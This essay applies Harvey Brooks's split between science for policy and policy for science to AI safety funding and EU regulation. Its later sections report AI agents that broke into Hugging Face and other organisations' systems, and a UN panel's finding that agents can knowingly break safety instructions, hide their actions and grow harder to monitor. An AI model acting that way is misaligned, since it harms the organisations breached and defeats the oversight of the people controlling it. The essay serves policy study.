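# Harvey Brooks's "science for policy" and "policy for science", applied to AI

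## What Harvey Brooks distinguished in 1964

In 1964 the American physicist Harvey Brooks separated two meanings of "science policy". The first is the use of scientific knowledge in public decisions, as when a government asks physicists whether a missile defence would work. The second is decisions about science itself, such as how much money research receives, which fields get priority, and who runs the laboratories. People who study science and government now usually call the first "science for policy" and the second "policy for science".

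Brooks (1915–2004) came to science policy as a working scientist and government adviser. According to Branscomb (2014), *Harvey Brooks*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, he worked on a homing torpedo during the war and then on reactor development at General Electric. He later took a chair in applied physics at Harvard, where he was dean of engineering and applied sciences from 1957 to 1975. In 1958 he joined the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), the panel of scientists that advised US presidents from 1957 to 1973, and he served into 1964.

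In 1964 Brooks published a chapter called "The Scientific Adviser" in *Scientists and National Policy-Making*, a collection edited by Robert Gilpin and Christopher Wright. Solly Zuckerman, then chief scientific adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence, reviewed the book that June and did not much like it. But in his review, *Scientists and Government*, Zuckerman (1964) singled out Brooks as the only one of the ten contributors who appeared to know the Washington advisory committees at first hand. By his summary, the chapter covers how the committees interlock, what officials look for in an adviser, how far advisers represent other scientists, and what happens when they disagree. It also discusses the complaint that advisers stray into politics and finance. Zuckerman does not mention the distinction for which people now cite the chapter.

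### The two halves

Later writers define the two terms in slightly different ways. Evans and Matthews (2024), in *Public advocates, private advisors*, define science for policy as the way scientific data and analysis inform government decisions, and policy for science as the laws, principles, regulations and budget priorities that support research. Pielke and Betsill (1997), in *Policy for science for policy*, include peer review in policy for science, along with the allocation of money, so the term also covers decisions scientists make among themselves. They define science for policy as the production of useful knowledge for decision makers, whereas Evans and Matthews refer only to its use. When a government funds research to answer a particular question, the funding is policy for science under either definition, but the research itself already counts as science for policy under Pielke and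 Betsill's.

The nuclear test ban is a typical 1960s example of science for policy. A president considering such a treaty needs to know whether instruments would detect a secret explosion. Physicists can estimate the chance of detection, but whether that chance is good enough to rely on is a political judgement, over which they have no special authority. According to Bridger, in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, many elite physicists went beyond giving estimates after Sputnik and used their influence to press for stronger arms control, an effort that ended in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. They also pressed for more government support of research.

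Zuckerman put federal spending on science by then at nearly 15 per cent of a $100 billion budget, with most of the science money going to defence and space. Before the Second World War, the government had spent only a fraction of that sum on science. In a 1967 article on the allocation of resources, Brooks wrote that until the war the United States had no general theory of how government and science should relate. Agencies paid for research that served their own missions. In the mid-1960s, people were only beginning to examine federal research as a single activity that somebody might plan.

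One result was *Basic Research and National Goals*, a report that an Academy panel wrote for the House of Representatives' Committee on Science and Astronautics. Brooks sat on the panel and contributed a chapter on the future support of basic research. The report was purely policy for science, and it reached Congress as advice from scientists, just as an opinion on the test ban reached the president. The subject of the decision, rather than who gives the advice, therefore separates policy for science from science for policy.

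*The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, a chapter from a 1970s book, notes that the great majority of government's scientific advisers deal with small decisions, such as the choice of materials for military equipment, or review grant requests from their fellow scientists. Choosing a material is science for policy and reviewing a grant is policy for science, so Brooks's distinction applies to routine advice too. On the big decisions of the period, such as whether to ban DDT or deploy the Safeguard missile defence, the chapter argues that providing information was not the advisers' main contribution, because officials usually got plenty of it from their own staff.

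### The wording and its origin

The usual account of Brooks simplifies two points, the first of which is his wording. Guston, in *Science Policy*, gives Brooks's terms as "policy for science" and "science in policy". "In" suggests that science is one ingredient of a decision that remains political, while "for" suggests that scientists deliver something to officials. Brooks evidently had no strong objection to "for", since he later edited a book with C. L. Cooper called *Science for Public Policy*. Branscomb, Pielke and Betsill, and Evans and Matthews all write "science for policy", which has become the standard term. Pichler, König and colleagues (2026) write of "science-for-policy ecosystems" in an editorial in *Science, Policy, and Advice*.

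Branscomb records in a note that Brooks credited the distinction to W. O. Baker of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Branscomb attributes this to "customary modesty" and cites nothing by Baker, so the claim rests on Brooks's word, which there is no obvious reason to doubt. Evans and Matthews misdate Brooks's chapter to 1967, but *Scientists and the Policy Process* (Leiserson, 1965), a paper first delivered in September 1964, already cites it from the Gilpin and Wright volume.

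### One committee, two kinds of advice

The distinction responded to a practical problem at PSAC. In the committee's first years, its members took the president's military and space goals as given and advised on the best technical means of reaching them. Then, under Kennedy, the president's science adviser Jerome Wiesner asked Brooks to chair a study of how government agencies supported science, so the committee was now advising on government support for its members' own profession. Branscomb says Brooks saw clearly that presidents almost always wanted science for policy, while the scientific community cared keenly about policy for science. Because one committee supplied both, people could reasonably suspect it of a conflict of interest. According to Branscomb, Brooks recognised this suspicion and often addressed it.

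The conflict of interest is worse in policy for science than in science for policy. A physicist who tells the president that a test ban is verifiable may be biased, but his salary does not depend on the treaty. A physicist who tells the president that physics needs more money is the best available judge of what physics could achieve, but is also among those who would receive the money. Separating the two questions lets an official ask which one a piece of advice answers and how far to discount it, though the conflict remains. Brooks later used the terms "scientific opportunity" and "social need" to discuss who should judge what.

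PSAC's end showed that conflicts over advice could also threaten research funding. In a separate essay, *Science, Politics, and U.S. Democracy*, Branscomb describes how a PSAC member testified to Congress on the antiballistic missile system that President Nixon wanted. Nixon had let it be known that members could testify on either side, and the member said that he spoke only for himself. The press nevertheless took the testimony as a sign that PSAC had given Nixon unwelcome advice, and in January 1973 Nixon abolished the committee. He also told his staff to cut off federal research funds to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because Wiesner, by then its president, opposed the same missile system, but the staff did not carry out the order.

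Guston describes the two domains as "separate, albeit interacting". That seems a fair reading of Brooks, whose own later version leaves room for overlap. In *Knowledge and Action*, Brooks (1973) asked how to organise, staff and direct the search for knowledge to get the most scientific progress from a given investment. He also asked how to connect knowledge to the needs of policy and action, and this second question covered the search for new knowledge as well as the use of existing knowledge. So a decision about what to study next can fall under either question, depending on whether the aim is progress in the field or help with a public problem.

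Pielke and Betsill go further and argue that analysts should join science for policy with policy for science, using the ozone layer as their example. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the work that raised the alarm about chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans. Congress responded in 1975 by adding research on the upper atmosphere to NASA's duties, which is policy for science. In 1977 it amended the Clean Air Act to require the head of the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate any substance that might reasonably be expected to affect the stratosphere and so endanger public health or welfare. Congress had decided in advance what kind of finding would oblige the government to act. In the early 1980s some members of Congress tried to remove that obligation and leave the agency with only research. They could also cite a 1982 Academy study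 that suggested a smaller threat than scientists had feared. The attempt failed, and in 1984 an environmental group sued the agency. In Pielke and Betsill's account, the lawsuit drew the United States back into action on ozone.

They conclude that this legal link mattered more than NASA's skill in managing research, arguing against a rival account that gives NASA most of the credit. This is their interpretation of one case, with acid rain as supporting evidence. They still need Brooks's two terms, because describing the link requires naming what it connects.

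Guston uses the distinction differently, to check what a programme leaves out. He was commenting on a US proposal for a "science of science policy" that covered only public and private investment in research and the returns on it. He observed that even a broader definition, including institutions and expertise as well as budgets, would cover only half of science policy as Brooks had defined it.

### The distinction in a later White House

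PSAC's successor, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), adopted Brooks's terms. President George H. W. Bush created the council in 1990, and its members are scientists, engineers and executives appointed by the president. Its 1992 mission statement listed "policy for science and technology as well as science and technology for policy" as one of three areas of work, and described the boundaries as "not clear-cut". The charter under President Obama also covered both halves, but without Brooks's terms. The council was to advise on policy that affects science and on the scientific information that other policies need.

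Evans and Matthews studied the council's history from 1990 to 2023. They drew on 19 oral history interviews with former members, on official records and publications, and on archives that include letters, internal White House communications and draft reports. Their main finding is that the council has always both given substantive advice and lent presidents visible scientific support for their decisions. The balance between the two has shifted with funding, the administration's agenda, the president's attention and the priorities of the council's leaders. Funding was often short. Before 2012 the council's budget averaged about $600,000 a year, while PSAC's came to more than $10 million after adjustment for inflation.

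They also found that most of the council's reports concerned policy for science. Universities, science education and industrial competitiveness came up under successive presidents. Two reports under President Trump, on "industries of the future", covered AI as one of five fields in which the United States should strengthen its lead. Science for policy tended to come when a president asked for it or a crisis required it, as with the H1N1 influenza pandemic. Some of the council's clearest successes were of this kind, such as a report on hearing technologies that led to a rule letting Americans buy hearing aids over the counter.

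If Branscomb is right about what presidents want, this is an odd record for a president's own council. Scientists may return to the subject they care about most when they have some freedom to choose. But the White House approves the council's topics, so presidents and their science advisers must have been content with the result, perhaps because support for research is popular. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because its interviews are with people who served on the council, and Evans and Matthews say that researchers have yet to trace how and when the council's recommendations turn into policy.

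### What the distinction is not, and how it maps onto AI

Brooks sorted decisions by their subject. His division is easily confused with the one between basic and applied research, which sorts research by its aim. The Academy wrote *Basic Research and National Goals* and a later companion report on applied science for Congress, and both were policy for science. Both types of research can also inform a decision. For example, the atmospheric studies that Congress assigned to NASA in 1975 were fairly basic and mostly done by academics, but they addressed a regulatory question.

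The distinction also does not concern AI as a tool. When a ministry uses a language model to summarise public comments, or a chemist uses one to look for new compounds, that use alone is neither science for policy nor policy for science. But a decision to buy such tools for university scientists would be policy for science, as would a decision to buy them microscopes.

In AI, policy for science covers decisions about who funds AI safety research (research on understanding, measuring and reducing the harm AI systems may cause), who carries it out and which problems come first. Science for policy covers how governments use expert knowledge about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to decide what to require of the companies that build it. No publication appears to have applied Brooks by name to AI safety, so this mapping extends his distinction and is not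 an established reading.

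## Policy for science: funding AI safety research and setting its priorities

A funder of AI safety research has to decide which problems and researchers to support, how much to spend, and who should make these decisions. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) was an early paper to treat research funding as a separate area of AI policy. Brundage and Bryson argued that the United States already had an AI policy, because federal agencies, many of them military, had paid for much of the field's research. They were responding to others who said it was too soon for any AI policy.

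Brundage and Bryson wanted a larger civilian share of that funding, and dedicated money for the ethical, policy and safety questions that researchers mostly studied on their own time or with private support. They also warned against repeating the Human Genome Project's approach, a separate programme on ethical, legal and social implications that by most accounts changed neither policy nor the technical research. They therefore recommended building safety work into technical projects where possible.

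### Criteria for choosing

The best-known criteria for dividing research money come from *Criteria for scientific choice* (Weinberg, 1964), which Alvin Weinberg, a physicist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, published just before Brooks's 1964 chapter. Weinberg expected science's demands to reach the limit of what society could afford. The government would then have to choose among fields, such as high-energy physics and oceanography, and among institutions, such as universities, government laboratories and industry. His criteria deal with the choice among fields.

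Weinberg's internal criteria are whether a field is ready to make progress and whether its researchers are able. His three external criteria concern the value of the research outside the field. Technological merit is its use for some practical end, scientific merit is how much it helps scientists understand neighbouring fields, and social merit is its contribution to human welfare. In *Two open letters* by Weisskopf and Weinberg (1964), the physicist Victor Weisskopf accepted all three external criteria but disagreed with Weinberg on another point.

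Brooks later considered who should do the judging. He held that experts are the best judges of scientific opportunity, meaning how likely a line of research is to make progress if funded. Representative lay people, in dialogue with experts, may judge social need, meaning how much society would gain if the research succeeded, and how to balance need against opportunity. The dialogue is necessary because need depends partly on technical facts. For example, estimating how much society would gain from a method for catching deceptive AI systems requires some idea of how often such systems deceive.

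Weinberg's and Brooks's schemes overlap but don't match exactly. Weinberg's internal criteria are close to what Brooks calls opportunity, and social merit is close to what Brooks calls need. Scientific merit falls between the two, because Weinberg counts it as external but only scientists can tell whether a result would help a neighboring field.

### An invented example

Suppose a public fund has £6 million and receives three proposals, each of which would use all of it. Proposal A is for a better test of how often AI models cheat on programming tasks. Proposal B is for ways to monitor AI agents that work in large teams. Proposal C is for a mathematical guarantee that a system more capable than its supervisors will still follow their instructions. Each proposal gets a score from 0 to 10 for opportunity and another for need. The fund's board picks a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, for opportunity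 and gives the remainder to need:

total = *w* × opportunity + (1 − *w*) × need

| Proposal | Opportunity | Need | Total if *w* = 0.8 | Total if *w* = 0.5 | Total if *w* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cheating test | 9 | 4 | **8.0** | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| B: monitoring agents | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | **7.0** | 7.0 |
| C: mathematical guarantee | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 6.0 | **8.4** |

Proposal A wins when *w* is above 0.6, B when it is between 0.375 and 0.6, and C when it is below 0.375. The underlying scores stay the same, so the board's choice of weight determines which proposal is funded.

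Experts can still change the outcome by correcting a score. Suppose they persuade the board that AI systems are now good enough at mathematics to raise C's opportunity from 2 to 5. Then C comes first even with equal weights, at 7.5. The nonprofit Resolution has made a similar argument in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, that frontier systems have only now become able to make nontrivial progress on alignment theory, and specialists can check that claim. But no finding about AI would show that *w* should be 0.5 rather than 0.2, because the weight represents how strongly the public prefers a likely small gain to an unlikely large one, which is a political judgement.

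The board could avoid setting weights by multiplying each proposal's chance of success by its benefit, but it would still make a value judgement when it set the benefit figures. If the scores stand for chances of 90, 70 and 20 per cent and benefits of 4, 7 and 10, B wins with 4.9, ahead of A with 3.6 and C with 2.0. But someone who thinks that losing control of advanced AI would be five times worse than the board assumed would put C's benefit at 50, which would move C into first place with 10. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that every framework for scoring proposed AI rules contains value choices, including how it weighs its components, and that its designers should make those choices visible.

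### How funders set priorities now

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is the closest thing to an agreed list of priorities. About 100 people from universities, AI companies and government institutes in several countries contributed to it after a meeting in Singapore in April 2025. It builds on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks. The Consensus divides the field into assessing the risks of AI systems, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after their release. In the invented example, A would count as assessment, B as control and C as development. A funder can use the list to look for gaps, but still has to decide how much money to give each area.

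The Alignment Project shows how a government body chooses what research to fund. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, set up this fund in July 2025 to support alignment research, the part of AI safety research on how to make AI systems follow human intent and stay under human control. The fund started with just over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Other backers include Canadian and Australian government institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropies.

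More than 800 applications came from 42 countries, and 60 projects won grants. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI first assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. It then helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals.

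Feasibility and team capability match Weinberg's internal criteria, while relevance and actionability are closer to his external ones. Experts seem to have judged all four. Ministers and donors made an earlier, broader lay judgement when they decided that alignment research deserved a fund. This was a smaller role for lay judgement than Brooks had in mind, because the selection process set the balance between ambitious projects and those likely to succeed.

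One of the winning projects shows how hard social merit can be to judge. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method whose results should be easier to predict, and therefore easier to steer towards safe behaviour. They will also test whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance. Those gains might count against the project for a reviewer who worries that AI is advancing too fast, but in its favour for one who wants economic growth.

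AISI's plans for the fund have already changed. In February 2026 it said that applications for the next round would open that summer. By August it had posted a notice on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants. This matters to university researchers, who need to know that money will continue before they take on doctoral students.

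AISI used a similar process for a separate scheme on protecting infrastructure and social systems as AI spreads into them. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, which an expert panel then assessed. Twenty projects received up to £200,000 each.

### How much money there is

Philanthropy provides far more funding than these competitions do. The most useful overview is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest that gives best guesses for eleven funders. The five largest are below.

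| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| SFF | $35m | $30m |

With the smaller funders included, the figures add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, because some of the funders give to others on the list. The 2026 estimates are also rough. The estimate for Longview is twice what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* sets out a plan to spend at least $1 billion across all the foundation's causes, which also include curing diseases. The estimate for the foundation is a guess based on that plan and its grants so far.

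Even so, Coefficient Giving almost certainly dominates. The foundation, formerly called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In July 2026 it committed $160 million to Resolution, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this its biggest grant yet for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The commitment is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. It took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, and a private foundation can move that fast partly because it doesn't have to run an open competition or answer to voters for the result.

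Government totals are harder to compare. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for AISI to fund testing of AI systems and development of technical standards, as well as research. The same package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Whether that counts as AI safety research depends on whether one is thinking of natural outbreaks or of attacks that AI makes easier.

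The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists AI as an agency-wide investment, but that category covers much more than safety. In July 2026 the U.S. government also pledged $5 billion to boost the use of AI in science, while overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. The pledge is policy for science, but it is not money for AI safety, and neither it nor the NSF category gives a federal total for safety research.

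The two countries' agencies also differ in purpose. AISI funds research to serve a mission, whereas the National Science Foundation mainly supports fields of science. Brooks saw advantages and disadvantages in both approaches and thought the tension between them was creative. A mission agency tends to favour work it can use soon, so a science agency is better suited to work whose use is still unclear, which may include much of the theory behind alignment.

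The largest gap is in AI companies' in-house spending on safety research. No reliable figure exists, and one would be hard to produce. OpenAI, for example, describes much of its safety work as closely tied to building and releasing models, so anyone estimating its spending would have to decide which of its engineers' hours count as safety research.

Companies' support for outside researchers is easier to see, but much of it is computing power rather than cash. Nvidia has promised British safety researchers computing worth $250 million over five years, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits per grant for research on models whose weights anyone can download. Adding such pledges to cash grants would give a misleading total, since the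 supplier sets the price of the computing. For all these reasons, any worldwide total for AI safety research funding is guesswork.

### The case for public funding

The main argument for public funding is that safety knowledge is a public good. If one company pays to discover a way to control advanced AI and publishes it, its rivals benefit without sharing the cost. If it keeps the method secret, the rest of the world stays less safe. Either way, companies will tend to spend less on this research than it is worth to society. Brundage and Bryson made this argument for research on controlling advanced AI, understanding how AI systems work, and forecasting the technology. They added that funding accountable to voters might suit research on the effects of commercial AI better than commercial money.

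Philanthropy can fill some of the gap, but much of the money that safety researchers now hope for would come from the AI industry's own success. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported Berger's projection that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. The projection assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on how highly investors value those companies. Public budgets also fluctuate, but they depend less directly on the share prices of a few firms.

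One objection to public funding is that the companies have the most capable models, the computing power and many of the best staff. On this view, a public grant pays an academic to run a worse version of an experiment that a company could run sooner, and it would be more efficient to leave the research to the companies or require them to do more of it.

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces its grant to the Alignment Project, OpenAI says that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, but that they have no such advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry, such as conceptual and theoretical work. It also argues that today's main methods may fail as AI advances, so someone should be working on ideas that don't fit any company's plans. OpenAI has an interest in looking generous, but it has less reason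 to play down its own advantages, so its concession that they are limited deserves some weight.

Money can also narrow the gap in resources. The Alignment Project gives its grantees cloud computing, paid access to models, and advice from AISI's researchers. Resolution plans to pay well above nonprofit and academic salaries, though it won't match the shares that frontier companies give their staff.

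This answers the objection for theory, and for experiments on small models or on systems that outsiders can use. The answer is weaker for research on how the largest models behave during training. Resolution plans no large training runs, and ordinary paid access to a finished model doesn't let an outsider retrain it or inspect its internal workings. For that work, a government would have to obtain access from the companies as well as pay the researchers.

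## Science for policy: AI expertise in regulation

A government can also get access to AI companies by law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has had the power to demand information from developers of the most capable AI models and to evaluate those models. It first used these powers a few weeks after a series of security incidents at leading AI companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In one incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In another, an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations.

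The Hugging Face breach illustrates part of the path from a finding about AI to a rule. Somebody has to produce evidence of what happened, and others have to weigh it alongside earlier research. Advisers then work out what it means for the law. Officials decide what to do, and must consider costs and values as well as the evidence.

### Producing the evidence

The first evidence was documents that both companies voluntarily gave to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), as summarised in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). AI regulators often face this difficulty because the companies they supervise hold most of the evidence about their own models.

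The AI Office would struggle to fill the gap alone. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect. The Commission has therefore hired outside specialists, including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Their job is to help regulators spot signs that a model could evade human oversight, according to The Irish Times (2026).

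### Putting it together

A single breach is weak evidence about how AI agents behave in general. To interpret it, officials need evidence synthesis, which means weighing many studies together to report what is known and how certain it is. The best-known synthesis in the field is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the 96 experts behind the first full edition, published in 2025, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD. A second edition, by more than 100 experts, followed in February 2026.

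The 2025 edition also drew on work that was not peer-reviewed. Its writers chose sources for their originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). This approach suits a field in which journals lag far behind events, but it makes the result depend heavily on the writers' judgement.

The report makes no policy recommendations because it is meant to give governments a shared understanding of the evidence. To recommend a rule, the writers would have to decide how much expense or delay to innovation a country should accept for a given reduction in risk. They would probably also lose the support of some of the governments that back the report, since those governments regulate AI in very different ways.

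The United Nations General Assembly established a newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It has 40 members from all regions, with Bengio as a co-chair. Its mandate includes an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face breach, on 21 September 2026.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) treats the breach as the meeting of three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and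 hide what they do. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to take that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The claim about training methods goes well beyond one breach, so it rests mostly on the wider research that the panel reviewed.

### Synthesis without consensus

Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, argues that AI has many ways to generate evidence and a few to synthesise it, but no real process for forming scientific consensus, by which he means general agreement among experts as rigorous evidence accumulates. The International AI Safety Report can record that experts disagree, but it is not meant to get the whole field to resolve the disagreement.

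Two of his examples matter directly to regulators. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to run evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed which evaluations those are. Lawmakers also use thresholds for the amount of computing used in training to decide which models a rule covers. Some researchers defend these thresholds, others call them a poor proxy for risk, and others would accept them only alongside other measures.

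Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to build consensus among AI researchers to inform policy. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, so it can bring the field together, and its reputation would lead governments to take the results seriously. He suggests starting with a standing working group, a one-year track for papers that help build consensus, and debates and surveys at the conference.

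His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate its experts, and a bureau selects authors for expertise and for balance across regions and disciplines. The authors seek agreement through repeated discussion rather than by voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods. Governments then review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

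Bommasani answers two objections he expects from researchers. The first is that policy is not the business of a scientific conference. He replies that NeurIPS already shapes scientific agreement through peer review, accepts policy papers and has often widened its scope. He adds that the conference could keep to questions that depend on technical expertise, such as which evaluations to trust, and leave aside whether governments should regulate AI. The second objection is that AI researchers are too divided. He points out that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it.

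Bommasani is less convincing on two other problems he raises. First, NeurIPS depends on the AI industry for much of its funding, and industry is well represented among its attendees and leaders. He thinks the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But the conference can't step aside from its sponsors as a reviewer can from a paper. Second, critics say the IPCC's search for agreement leads it to favour expected outcomes over extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, where officials most need help, so a consensus process might be least useful there.

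Bommasani wrote the paper before the UN panel was formed. He explained in a note that he left the panel out because its function was still unclear and President Trump's remarks at the United Nations had cast doubt on its role. The panel has since started work, but it consists of 40 appointed members, while he has in mind a process open to the whole field.

### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to turn evidence into advice. Their renewable two-year terms began on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most are academics, and the rest come from public bodies, independent research and civil society. Bengio is a member, as is Miles Brundage, who argued for public funding of safety research in a 2016 paper with Bryson. The Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the members'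 choice for chair and Nicolas Moës for vice-chair.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. At least four-fifths of the members must come from EU or European Free Trade Association countries. Members may not have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests.

The panel's main formal power is to issue a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model may meet those conditions once its training has used more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. A majority of all members must vote for an alert, which means 31 votes if every seat is filled.

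The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act on it or close it. If it acts, the Commission can demand documents from the company, evaluate the model or request measures to reduce the risk. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The model's developer must then assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

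The panel also depends on the AI Office for information. If a third of the members agree, the panel's rapporteur for a task can ask the office for a company's documents, but the office may refuse. When it agrees, only the rapporteur and the experts assigned to the task see the documents. These limits protect trade secrets, but they also mean most members would vote on an alert without seeing the confidential evidence behind it.

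So far the panel has mainly helped the AI Office ask better questions. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping human control, and afterwards contributed questions to the office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time and discussed its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes this work but mentions no qualified alert.

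### How much evidence a rule needs

"Reason to suspect" is a fairly low standard, and an alert only obliges the AI Office to consider acting. Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should have before they restrict what AI companies may do.

Bommasani and 19 co-authors argued in *Science* in July 2025 that evidence should inform AI policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also recommended focusing on marginal risk, the additional danger AI poses compared with existing tools such as search engines.

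In a 2024 article, 17 researchers, many of whom later signed the *Science* paper, argued that any "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence for the risks it addresses. Five months before the *Science* paper, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) responded in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warning that a high standard of evidence can delay necessary action.

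Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are much harder to measure than others. They also argue that the absence of past disasters is poor evidence that one won't happen, noting that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They point out that the 2024 article did not list the company ties of five of its 17 authors. The *Science* paper does list its authors' ties.

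Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by making them register models or report incidents. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine fully in place, while Britain and the United States had one each. Several American states have since passed disclosure laws.

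Both groups want public institutes that test AI systems, more disclosure, incident reporting and stronger outside research. The *Science* paper also cites tobacco as a warning. The EU's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic fit both positions because they restrict nothing and may show how often models escape.

Casper and colleagues argue convincingly for the least burdensome process rules. Little is lost if a company has to register a model that turns out to be harmless. But they extend the argument too quickly to all 15 measures, since independent risk assessments require time, money and access to confidential systems.

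The harder disagreement is over substantive rules, and neither group states how much evidence would justify one. The *Science* paper suggests settling this in advance, with protocols that tie a particular finding to a particular response. Congress did something similar for the ozone layer in 1977. Such a protocol can bring together people who expect different findings, but they still have to agree on which finding would trigger the response.

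### Why advice does not settle the decision

Roger Pielke, co-author of the ozone study, described four roles for scientific advisers in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. A pure scientist reports findings without regard to their use, and a science arbiter answers factual questions that officials ask. An issue advocate argues for a particular decision. An honest broker sets out the range of possible decisions and leaves the choice to others. Pielke objects to advisers who claim to report only the science while steering officials towards the outcome they prefer, but not to advocacy itself.

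The EU panel acts as a science arbiter when it advises on whether a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The UN panel comes closer to an honest broker when it reviews how aviation, medicine and cybersecurity manage danger. Three advocacy groups and researchers including Stuart Russell act as advocates in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, in which they urge the Commission to be ready to use evaluations, fines and removal from the market as well as information requests. A separate EU ethics group makes policy recommendations, and its November 2026 advice on AI appears in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*.

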